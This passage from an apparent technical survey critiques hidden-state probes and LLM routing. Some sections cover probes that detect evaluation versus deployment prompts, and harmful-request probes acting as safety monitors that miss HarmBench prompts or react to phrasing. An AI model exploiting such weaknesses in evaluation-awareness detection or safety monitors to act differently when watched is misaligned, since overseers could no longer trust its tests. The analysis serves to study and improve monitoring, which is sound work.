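Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context of a prompt. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the paired probe could have learned to recognise what ShareGPT users typically ask about. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only one of the four sets, and a probe could also learn DeepSeek-V3's style. The two probes also faced different tests. The paired probe's test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, while the standard probe had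 to classify two kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data.

Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models, and both probes labelled every prompt "deployment". Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also supports these doubts, because the prompts come from evaluation sets and a probe that had learned a general notion of evaluation should have flagged at least some of them.

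Asking the model whether a prompt is an evaluation doesn't avoid the confounder. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the verdicts of 32 open models and model variants on the same four sets. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model reached 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, where format and purpose go together, but 0.491 on the four sets.

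### Text-only baselines

The easiest check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same training and test split. Choo and colleagues, for example, trained a bag-of-words classifier. Such classifiers usually give rare words more weight (TF-IDF). Classifiers that use short sequences of characters can also pick up layout such as "(A)". The simplest baseline uses only the text's length.

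These baselines can show that a test set is too easy. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined 400 prompts that other groups had used to test their evaluation probes. A bag-of-words baseline using 725 words separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.595. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

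In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) mainly tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after further training of the model, but also compared the probes with text classifiers on prompts that are hard to classify by their words. The probes were trained on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos tested only on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

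The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The smallest margin was 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they evidently responded partly to the appearance of harm. Tsatsos recommends reporting a text-only baseline beside every probe, on the original test and on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on.

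A probe's advantage over text-based baselines depends on the label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was at most 3 percentage points better than the strongest prompt-based baseline at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. It beat TF-IDF by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must carry that information. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise reports that a word-statistics classifier did much worse than a probe on new datasets.

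A text's subject is mostly visible in its words, so text baselines should do well at identifying it. This limits what comparing them with a domain probe can establish. If a bag-of-words classifier matches the probe, the hidden states offer no practical advantage on that test, but the probe may still be detecting the subject, since words like "ibuprofen" are good evidence that a text is about medicine. If the probe does better, it has used information that the baseline cannot represent, which could be the subject, word order or the template.

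### Control tasks and selectivity

Another worry is that a probe might learn the task by itself, from the labels, with the hidden states serving only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word of the vocabulary. If "ran" drew tag 7, the correct answer for every occurrence of "ran" was 7, whatever the sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

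selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have reached its real-task score largely by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

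The random-label control needs a different design for whole texts. A probe can memorise a word's random label and apply it when the word recurs in new sentences. But texts don't recur, so a probe trained on random labels for individual texts would score at chance on new ones, however powerful it was. Random labels are still useful when a study reports how well a boundary fits its own training data, as Saglam and colleagues did with abstracts. Fitting boundaries to shuffled labels would have shown how much of the separation came from the number of dimensions alone.

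A control for domain probes could instead use the structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so one control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC was on average 0.284 higher than the second control's, so they must have used more than position.

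In a domain experiment, source would replace position. The first control would give every benchmark a random label. If a probe learns these labels easily, it could have learned the domain labels by recognising the benchmarks too. The second control would shuffle the domain labels within each benchmark. This requires benchmarks that cover several domains, such as MMLU, because shuffling changes nothing when all the labels are the same.

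Ordinary control tasks rule out memorisation by a domain probe, but not confounders. The format-only probe in the worked example scores 90% on the real labels and would score about 50% on labels drawn at random for each item, so its selectivity would be 40 points even though it detects nothing about the subject. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too generous for domain probes.

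*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also disputes Hewitt and Liang's interpretation of the control score. It points out that hidden states encode which word they belong to, so a probe can use them to learn a random tag for each word. The paper's own probing method scored 74% on such a control task and looked unselective, although separate tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the hidden states make words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

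### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of n texts, but only Alice knows the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version, she sends the first t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, the total length is

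L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum runs over all the later labels and p is the probability that the most recent probe gives to the correct one.

If 1,000 texts each have one of two labels, sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe learns the distinction from 100 texts using one model's hidden states, and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.95. Each of the remaining 900 labels takes 0.074 bits, so the total is about 167 bits. With another model's hidden states, the probe needs 500 texts to reach the same accuracy, and the total is about 537 bits. The first model therefore represents the distinction in a form that is much easier for a probe to learn.

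Description length distinguished the real grammatical tags from the random ones more reliably than accuracy did. A probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the layer seems to encode the random tags better. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two sets of tags wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

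In a second set of experiments, on grammatical tags, they compared ELMo with a copy in which they had randomised all the weights above the word vectors. Probes on the first layer above the word vectors scored 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the randomised one, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. An untrained network is a useful baseline for domain probes too. Even random layers pass on information about which words a text contains, so the comparison shows how much of the result depends on training.

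Description length doesn't rule out confounders either, and it could make the problem worse. A probe can learn the difference between free-form and multiple-choice items from a few examples. If format predicts the domain label well, the labels will compress well, and the short code may look like strong evidence that the model represents the domain.

### Held-out sources

A more direct test is to train on some sources and test on others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes for malicious prompts on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the training sources, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs in each class, was usually above 95%. The probes recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was not among the training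 sources.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts but keep their grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to 96%, so the probe must have reacted to the phrasing. The result covers only probes trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset, though, and Devbunova's paired training suggests that better training data can change what a probe learns.

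A probe with low accuracy on a new source may still separate the classes at a different threshold. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the dangerous prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, although their AUC there was well above chance. The scores of all the toxic prompts had shifted down. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy distinguishes this kind of shift from a real loss of information.

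Good results on a new source don't rule out every confounder. If all the available law benchmarks are multiple choice, a probe that detects only the format will pass the test on each of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K and MATH500 both consist of free-standing mathematics problems, which look visibly different from programs and history questions. Some classifiers scored 99% on MATH500, but that doesn't prove that they recognised mathematics.

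Training within one benchmark has the opposite weakness. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained their classifier only on MMLU, where every subject has the same answer format, so it couldn't use the format to tell subjects apart. But the training data also contained no mathematics in any other form, which may be why the classifier misrouted so many of the GSM8K word problems.

### Paired designs

When a probe fails on held-out sources, paired texts can show what went wrong. The texts in each pair differ in only one respect, and the researcher checks whether the probe's label changes only when the domain does. This test needs two kinds of pair. The ibuprofen question should get the same label whether it is written as free text or as a multiple-choice item. Two multiple-choice questions of similar length should get different labels if one is about the dose of a drug and the other is about the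 notice period in a contract.

It helps to count a pair of examples only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that ignores the difference between them gives both the same answer and gets no credit. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses this scoring to test whether hidden states reflect how a piece of evidence bears on different causal questions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier got 21 of 49 pairs right using hidden states and 4 using TF-IDF. Choo and colleagues' queries with misleading wording serve a similar purpose.

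Matched pairs of prompts can produce a misleading probe if they all use the same wording. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), its probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features because it is built from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. But Noël put identical tasks into 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment wordings and computed the average difference in hidden states for each combination. Repeating the calculation with the same wordings but different tasks gave an almost identical direction, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the average cosine was only 0.37. Careful matching removes differences in topic and length, but the resulting direction can still be specific to one phrasing. Using many phrasings remedies this, but adding more tasks hardly helps.

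### Is format part of the domain?

One could argue that a probe that recognises legal texts by their phrasing, or mathematical texts by their symbols, has still recognised the domain. If a domain is a corpus from one source, as Koehn and Knowles define it, then format, length and vocabulary are all part of the domain.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a probe reads the domain or something that accompanies it. Someone selecting training data for a translation system wants texts with the right phrasing as well as the right subject. A company whose legal queries all arrive through one form can safely use the form's layout to identify them, as long as the layout stays the same. In these cases, the correlation in the training data will also hold in use, so the classifier only has to work.

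It fails when the inputs will come from elsewhere or when the claim is about what the model represents. A router trained on benchmarks will receive questions that users type in their own words. Here the correlation between subject and format is mostly a product of how people build benchmarks. On the web, Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are almost independent. (Answer format might still help a router choose a model, but then the router should treat it as format and not as evidence of the subject.)

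Vocabulary is a harder case than format because a subject can't be completely separated from its words. A useful test is whether changing a property would change the label a careful reader gives. Turning the ibuprofen question into a multiple-choice item leaves it medical, so answer format is a confounder for a topic label. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "printer ink" and "adult" with "office" changes the subject, so those words are part of the topic. The result depends on how the label is defined, and if the label is genre, layout may be essential and the drug's name irrelevant.

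### A minimum design

Choo and colleagues combined held-out sources with text baselines, but not to identify subjects. A study that claims to find the subject of a text in hidden states, and not just something that accompanies it, would need at least the following:

1. A definition of the domain labels, with a list of the properties that should not affect them, such as answer format, length, template and language.
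2. Every domain in at least two formats, in equal numbers and with similar lengths. Each format needs several templates, and if a language model rewrites any of the texts, it should rewrite all of them.
3. Several sources for each domain, of which at least one, in both formats, stays out of training and out of the choice of layer.
4. Baselines that use only length and format, only words, and only character sequences, plus a small text encoder. All of them should get the same labels and the same training texts as the probe.
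5. The same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and on labels shuffled within each source.
6. Separate results for every combination of domain, format and held-out source, with AUC as well as accuracy. With 400 texts per combination, the standard error of an accuracy figure is at most 2.5 percentage points. The most important results are for combinations that are rare in ordinary benchmarks, such as free-form law questions and multiple-choice mathematics, because a probe that relies on format will fail there first.

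## Choosing between models: domain or competence

Even a probe that reliably identifies a text's domain gives a router only part of the information it needs to choose a model. The router also has to estimate which model will answer the query well, and at what price. A domain label can replace this estimate if the models' strengths differ by domain. Otherwise, it may be better to predict each model's success directly than to identify the domain.

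### Utility

Routing studies often combine quality and price in a single number. For a query x and a model m, the utility is

u(x, m) = r(x, m) − λ · c(x, m),

where r is the reward (often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) and c is the cost of the answer in dollars. The cost penalty λ sets how much reward the user would give up to save a dollar.

Suppose model A answers 80% of queries correctly at $0.01 each, and model B answers 70% correctly at $0.001 each. At λ = 5, A has a utility of 0.75 and B has 0.695. At λ = 20, A falls to 0.60 and B only to 0.68. They change places where

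0.80 − 0.01λ = 0.70 − 0.001λ,

which gives λ = 0.10 / 0.009, or about 11. In everyday terms, each additional correct answer from A costs 9 cents, so A is the better choice for anyone to whom a correct answer is worth more than that.

A router estimates the reward and cost of every model and picks the one with the highest estimated utility. Researchers usually compare the result with the best single model, which answers every query, and with an oracle, which uses recorded results to pick the best model for each query. No real router can do this, but the oracle sets an upper limit.

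### What a correct label leaves out

Suppose A and B answer the same 100 medical questions. A gets 80 right and B gets 70, including 12 that A gets wrong. A router that uses only the label "medical" has to send all 100 to the same model. If cost doesn't matter, it chooses A and gets 80 right for $1.00. The oracle sends A only the 22 questions that A alone answers correctly and sends the rest to B, getting 92 right for about $0.30. The label is correct for all 100 questions, but it doesn't identify the ones that only one model gets right.

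*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* measures how much this matters on two collections of recorded answers. RouterBench has answers from 11 models to 34,771 queries drawn from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. SPROUT has answers from 13 models to 43,887 queries drawn from six benchmarks. The models in both collections are old. RouterBench includes GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and Llama 2 70B, and SPROUT includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

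The simplest router in the comparison is a lookup table. It assigns each benchmark the model with the highest average utility on that benchmark's training queries. A finer table does the same for each subject within a benchmark, where the data contain subject labels. Nearest-neighbour routing uses no labels. It finds the 100 training queries whose vectors are most similar to that of the new query, averages each model's recorded rewards and costs on them, and picks the model with the highest resulting utility. These are the average utilities over 13 values of λ from 0 to 500, on new queries from the same benchmarks:

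| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| Table by benchmark | 0.721 | 0.810 |
| Table by benchmark and subject | 0.723 | 0.812 |
| Nearest neighbours, semantic embeddings | 0.728 | 0.819 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.735 | 0.821 |
| Oracle | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The tables use the true labels, but predicted ones work just as well. A linear classifier on semantic embeddings (vectors that are close together for texts of similar meaning) identified the benchmark of 99.97% of the RouterBench queries, and the table's utility stayed at 0.721 with the predicted labels. Knowing the benchmark therefore closes only about 11% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and adding the subject raises this to about 12%.

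Nearest-neighbour routing on semantic embeddings is only slightly better than the finer table, although it chooses a different model for 29% of the queries on RouterBench and 48% on SPROUT. Most of these changes matter little on average. The scores are similar because, on both collections, at least 95% of a query's neighbours come from its own benchmark, so averaging over the neighbours is almost the same as looking up the benchmark.

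### How far a task label goes

Other routers run into the same limit. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and Lee (2026) summarises its main results in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*. Methods with very different designs reached almost the same accuracy. The top five were on average 0.22 percentage points apart, and the best trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points. A nearest-neighbour router on an ordinary text encoder was among the top two on all five benchmarks. The hardest 11% to 35% of queries accounted for 70% to 91% of the gap to the oracle.

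If the design of the router hardly matters, the gap still needs explaining. Lee studied it using 14 models available in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Lee then counted how many correct answers different lookup tables would have produced, without training a router.

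In the first run, the best single model answered 249 questions correctly and the oracle 280, a gap of 31. Using the best model for each task type recovered 19 of the 31. Lee then repeated the run with identical settings and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. By this rule the gap was 29 questions, and choosing by task type recovered 21 of them. Choosing a model for each combination of task type and language recovered another two. The remaining six questions were nearly all about coding.

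This is a far larger share than on RouterBench, where a table by benchmark improves on the best single model by only 0.0003 if cost is ignored. One reason may be that Lee's leading models are closely matched, so small differences can put a different one ahead on each task. RouterBench's older pool apparently has one model that is best, or nearly best, on every benchmark, so a router that ignores cost would gain little from recognising the domain.

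Another reason is that Lee used the same questions to choose the table's entries and to score them. With only 42 questions per task type, some models will lead by luck. Suppose fourteen models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and make their errors independently. Picking the best model for each task type afterwards would appear to beat the best single model by roughly 15 to 20 questions, even though none of them specialises. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but part of the 19 is probably luck. Lee acknowledges that the table's figures are not estimates of performance on new questions.

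The repeated run also gives a baseline for judging small gains. With identical settings, 5.37% of the 4,116 answers (294 questions times 14 models) changed between correct and incorrect. An oracle based on a single run counts some answers that were correct by chance, so no router can close the gap completely.

Lee's data also cannot separate the type of task from its source, because each task type comes from a single dataset. The mathematics questions, for instance, all come from a multilingual version of GSM8K. Lee points this out and suggests using at least two datasets for each task type.

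A table that chose the cheaper model when the accuracy difference looked unreliable got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model, so the table is the better choice on these questions at every λ. But a variant that sent all the coding questions to Grok 4.3 got 259 right for $0.51. The table's three additional correct answers cost 94 cents each, which is worth paying only if λ is below about 1.06, and a difference of three is well within the variation between runs.

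### Benchmarks the router has not trained on

Lookup tables have no entry for a new kind of query. The main experiment in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* therefore removes one benchmark at a time from the training data, trains the router on the rest and tests it on the missing one. The paper calls each benchmark a "family", so the missing one is a held-out family.

The team compared two ways of turning a query into a vector. The semantic embedding came from GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained for text similarity and search. The hidden state came from the last token at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generative model of the same size. Neither model received an added instruction or chat template. The queries, candidate models and routing rules were the same in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the choice of encoder better than most. However, it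 can't separate the effect of the training objective from other differences between the two models.

| Routing rule | RouterBench, semantic | RouterBench, hidden state | SPROUT, semantic | SPROUT, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| Linear regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
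| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
| Avengers-Pro (clustering) | 0.6662 | 0.6581 | 0.7439 | 0.7714 |

Without routing, the best single model, which the team selected on the training benchmarks separately for each λ, scored 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7575 on SPROUT. Nearest-neighbour routing was no better than this baseline when it used semantic embeddings, but it beat the baseline on both collections when it used hidden states. Hidden states also improved every other routing rule, except Avengers-Pro on RouterBench.

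The choice of layer wasn't critical. The team had picked layer 21 because it worked well in an earlier analysis of RouterBench, which could have favoured that layer. But nearest-neighbour routing on hidden states beat the semantic version at every layer from 15 to 28.

Semantic embeddings fail because similar topics or wording don't imply that the same models do well. When a query's own benchmark is held out, one other benchmark supplies on average 78% of the query's neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. That benchmark was also the best predictor of the differences between the models in 7 of 91 combinations of held-out benchmark and λ on RouterBench, fewer than the 15 or so expected by chance, and in 21 of 78 on SPROUT.

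Semantic neighbours were poor predictors even of accuracy alone. A model's average reward on them predicted its actual reward less well than its average over all the training queries. On both collections, its average reward on hidden-state neighbours was a better predictor than that overall average.

Family Adaptation, a rule that the team introduced, shows that the domain can still be useful for unfamiliar queries. It trains a classifier to recognise the training benchmarks. For a new query, it uses the classifier's probabilities as weights and estimates the utility of each model as

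û(x, m) = Σ p(f | x) · (r̄ − λ · c̄),

where the sum runs over the training benchmarks f, and r̄ and c̄ are the model's average reward and cost on f. If a query looks 70% like GSM8K and 30% like MMLU, the estimate combines the results on those two benchmarks in the same proportion. This is domain classification without a single final label. With semantic embeddings on RouterBench, it scored 0.7006, practically the same as nearest-neighbour routing with hidden states. On that collection, a better rule helped as much as a better vector. On SPROUT, it made up only about a third of the difference.

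### Answer format and the price of an answer

The improvement comes mostly from one benchmark in each collection. On RouterBench, GSM8K supplies about a fifth of the queries but almost 90% of the average gain from switching nearest-neighbour routing to hidden states. Utility on GSM8K rose from 0.41 to 0.57. On SPROUT, about 90% of the gain comes from OpenHermes, a large set of general instructions. Utility rose on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, though usually by much less, and fell on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

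On GSM8K, the semantic neighbours came mainly from MMLU, while the hidden-state neighbours came mainly from MBPP (programming tasks) and MT-Bench (open-ended requests). MBPP's tasks are further in subject from GSM8K's word problems than MMLU's mathematics questions are, but they share GSM8K's answer format, in which the model writes out an answer rather than picking a letter.

More generally, neighbours found with hidden states had the same answer format as the query (multiple choice or free-form) more often than those found with semantic embeddings. The shares were 99.9% versus 76% on RouterBench and 90% versus 59% on SPROUT. This makes sense given the models' training, since a model needs to represent what kind of answer a prompt calls for in order to generate a good continuation, while this matters much less for an encoder that searches for similar texts.

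The team tested this explanation by letting the semantic router choose only among training queries with the right answer format:

| Neighbours | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Semantic, same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

This restriction recovered 92% of the gain from hidden states on RouterBench, but only 27% on SPROUT. It also changes which benchmarks the neighbours come from, so format alone may not be responsible. Still, a developer could have obtained most of the RouterBench gain by labelling queries as multiple choice or free-form, a much simpler method than using a language model's hidden states. We don't know what else the hidden states contribute on SPROUT.

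Answer format could help a router in part because it predicts cost. A letter takes one token and a worked solution takes hundreds. On RouterBench, replacing only the semantic estimates of cost with estimates from hidden states raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, nearly the full gain. Replacing only the reward estimates raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the reward estimates helped more, raising utility from 0.7529 to 0.7709, while the cost estimates raised it only to 0.7560. Hidden states therefore helped mainly by predicting cost on RouterBench and by predicting which models would answer well on SPROUT.

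### When cost doesn't matter

At λ = 0, utility is average reward, and no router in the held-out comparison beat the best single model. On RouterBench, the best single model scored 0.792 and nearest-neighbour routing with hidden states scored 0.785. On SPROUT, the scores were 0.845 and 0.824. To beat the best single model at λ = 0, a router must find queries on which that model fails and a generally weaker one succeeds. At higher values of λ, it can also do so by finding queries that a cheap model answers well enough, which seems to be easier.

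The best single model is also a weaker baseline than its name suggests, because the team chose it without data from the held-out benchmark. At λ = 75 on RouterBench it scored 0.496, compared with 0.649 when the training data included all the benchmarks. Averaged over all values of λ, a single model chosen with this more representative data scored 0.699 on RouterBench and 0.787 on SPROUT, while nearest-neighbour routing with hidden states scored 0.701 and 0.773 on held-out benchmarks. The comparison is uneven, because the routers had no data from the benchmark they were tested on. But it suggests that a developer who can collect a few thousand typical queries may gain as much by using them to pick one model as by routing unfamiliar queries with hidden states.

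### Predicting success directly

Several groups have shown that a model's hidden states can predict whether it will answer a query correctly before it writes anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado et al., 2025) applied linear probes to hidden states from the question alone, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi et al., 2026) used similar predictions to select models. IntroLM applies the same principle by having its small model score its own chance of success.

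Varshney and colleagues point out that these methods usually read the hidden states of the model whose success they predict. This rules out commercial models whose developers don't give access to hidden states. Varshney and colleagues therefore use two models. An open "encoder" runs the prefill and supplies the hidden states, and the "target" is the model that may have to answer. The router learns from recorded results which of the encoder's hidden states go with correct answers from the target.

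The system works as follows:

1. It takes the encoder's hidden states from one layer in the upper half of the network and compresses them with PCA to between 50 and 300 numbers. It does this separately for each target, since different layers may suit different targets.
2. It joins the compressed vectors and passes them to a small neural network, which returns a probability of success for every target at once. The team trained ten copies of this network and averaged the predictions of the best five.
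3. It estimates the cost for each target from the length of the query and the median length of that target's answers in the training data.
4. It picks the target with the highest value of w · p − (1 − w) · C, where p is the probability of success, C is the cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w sets the importance of accuracy. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it works in the opposite direction to the λ above.)

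To find a good layer, Varshney and colleagues use a measure of how far apart the hidden states are for questions that the target gets right and wrong,

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for right and wrong answers and the denominator is the total variance within both groups. Choosing the layer with the highest J worked almost as well as trying every layer.

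The tests covered three pools of models, using new questions from the same benchmarks as the training data. The "frontier" pool has 11 large models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "small" pool has 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the "mixed" pool has nine models, from GPT-OSS 20B to Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains over the best single model in percentage points. The semantic figures are for the best router based on text embeddings.

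| Pool | Best single model | Oracle | Gain, hidden states | Gain, semantic | AUC, hidden states | AUC, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 65.4 | 89.3 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 0.856 | 0.804 |
| Small | 71.2 | 92.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.826 | 0.760 |
| Mixed | 82.2 | 89.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.882 | 0.807 |

On the frontier pool, the hidden-state router closed 46% of the gap to the oracle, a much larger share than any router in the RouterBench and SPROUT comparison. It also cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model, though that model may not be the most accurate. On the mixed pool, its advantage over the semantic router almost disappeared. All nine models answered more than half of those questions correctly, so the choice of model often made no difference.

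Hidden states also had their largest lead in AUC on the mixed pool. AUC here measures how well the router separates the questions a target model will get right from those it will get wrong. The two results are compatible because a router can raise its AUC by recognising questions that are hard for every model, but to choose between models it has to predict how they differ. Suppose it gives model A a 95% chance and model B a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly, and 40% and 30% on a hard one. These predictions may be very accurate and give a high AUC for both models, but if the models cost the same, the router picks A every time.

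### Competence may still be domain

A predictor of success can also do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 30% on another of equal size, a predictor that can only tell the two benchmarks apart has an AUC of 0.78, even though it can't distinguish easy from hard questions within either. The mixed pool combines MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a coding test and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions. Benchmark identity could therefore account for a good part of the AUC there.

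Varshney and colleagues ran two tests on this pool that help separate the possibilities. In one, they trained the router only on MMLU-Pro's science and technology questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences. Its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.9% for a router trained on everything. The router evidently doesn't need to have seen a subject in training. But the format stayed the same, and most of the models may do well on both sets of subjects. The semantic routers also transferred well. Two of them lost less accuracy than the hidden-state router (0.40 and 0.43 points, compared with 0.74), contrary to the paper's claim that its own method lost the least.

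The other test removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and used it as the test set. Accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a router trained on the exam, and the AUC was only 0.637, though still higher than the best semantic router's 0.554. Hidden states therefore carried some information about success that transferred to a new benchmark, but far less than the figures of 0.83 to 0.88 for familiar benchmarks suggest.

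Qwen3.5-122B was the best encoder for all 11 frontier models, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.91. Varshney and colleagues also report that another model's hidden states often predicted a target's success better than the target's own did. Qwen's hidden states can contain information about the question, such as its subject, format and difficulty, but not about the inner workings of GPT-5. The router learns from GPT-5's recorded results which of these properties matter. This kind of success prediction therefore depends more on a large model representing the query well than on a model judging its own ability.

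This makes domain and competence harder to separate. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* compares the two approaches directly and also finds no consistent winner. It adapts Varshney and colleagues' network to predict utility and runs it on the hidden states of the same 7-billion-parameter model. On held-out benchmarks in RouterBench, the network scored 0.6949, below two much simpler methods, Family Adaptation (0.7157) and nearest neighbours (0.7007). On SPROUT, it scored 0.7829 and beat both (0.7767 and 0.7731). Measuring how closely a text resembles known benchmarks can be as useful as training a network to predict success.

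### The cost of an extra forward pass

Varshney and colleagues estimate that, on the frontier pool, running a separate encoder adds 0.79% to total response time, about the same as its share of the cost. The overhead is small because the chosen model often writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

The single-layer method needs even less computation, because getting a hidden state from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct requires running only the first 21 of its 28 layers. The semantic encoder in the same comparison is about as large and uses its final layer, so replacing it with hidden states should reduce computation. A small text encoder would need less computation than either.

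The utilities above leave out the encoder's cost. At SPROUT's price for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, $0.20 per million input tokens, reading a 150-token question would cost $0.00003. That is 0.3% of the price of an answer from model A in the first example and 3% of the price of one from model B. Including this cost would reduce utility by 0.0006 at λ = 20 and by about 0.003 on average across the λ values in the RouterBench test. Nearest-neighbour routing with hidden states beat the best single model in that test by 0.039, so most of the gain would remain.

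The overhead matters more when all the candidates are cheap, when answers are short, or when prompts are long. If every candidate costs $0.0001 per query, the same pass adds 30% to the cost, and routing could easily cost more than it saves. Using one of the candidates as the encoder, as IntroLM does, can avoid some of this cost.

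## Experts and adapters selected by hidden states

The routers described so far are separate from the models they choose between. A mixture of experts routes inside the network, choosing experts for every token in every layer that contains them. It also comes closest to routing that is implicit in all three senses described earlier. But its router is not explicitly trained to sort texts by domain, so only experiments can show whether it does.

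### The routing rule

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture of experts replaces this block with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router, which is usually just a table of weights P with one row per expert. For a token with hidden state h, the router computes

g = P h,

which gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and returns

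output = Σ s_e · FFN_e(h),

where the sum runs over the selected experts, FFN_e is expert e, and the weights s_e grow with the scores and normally add up to 1.

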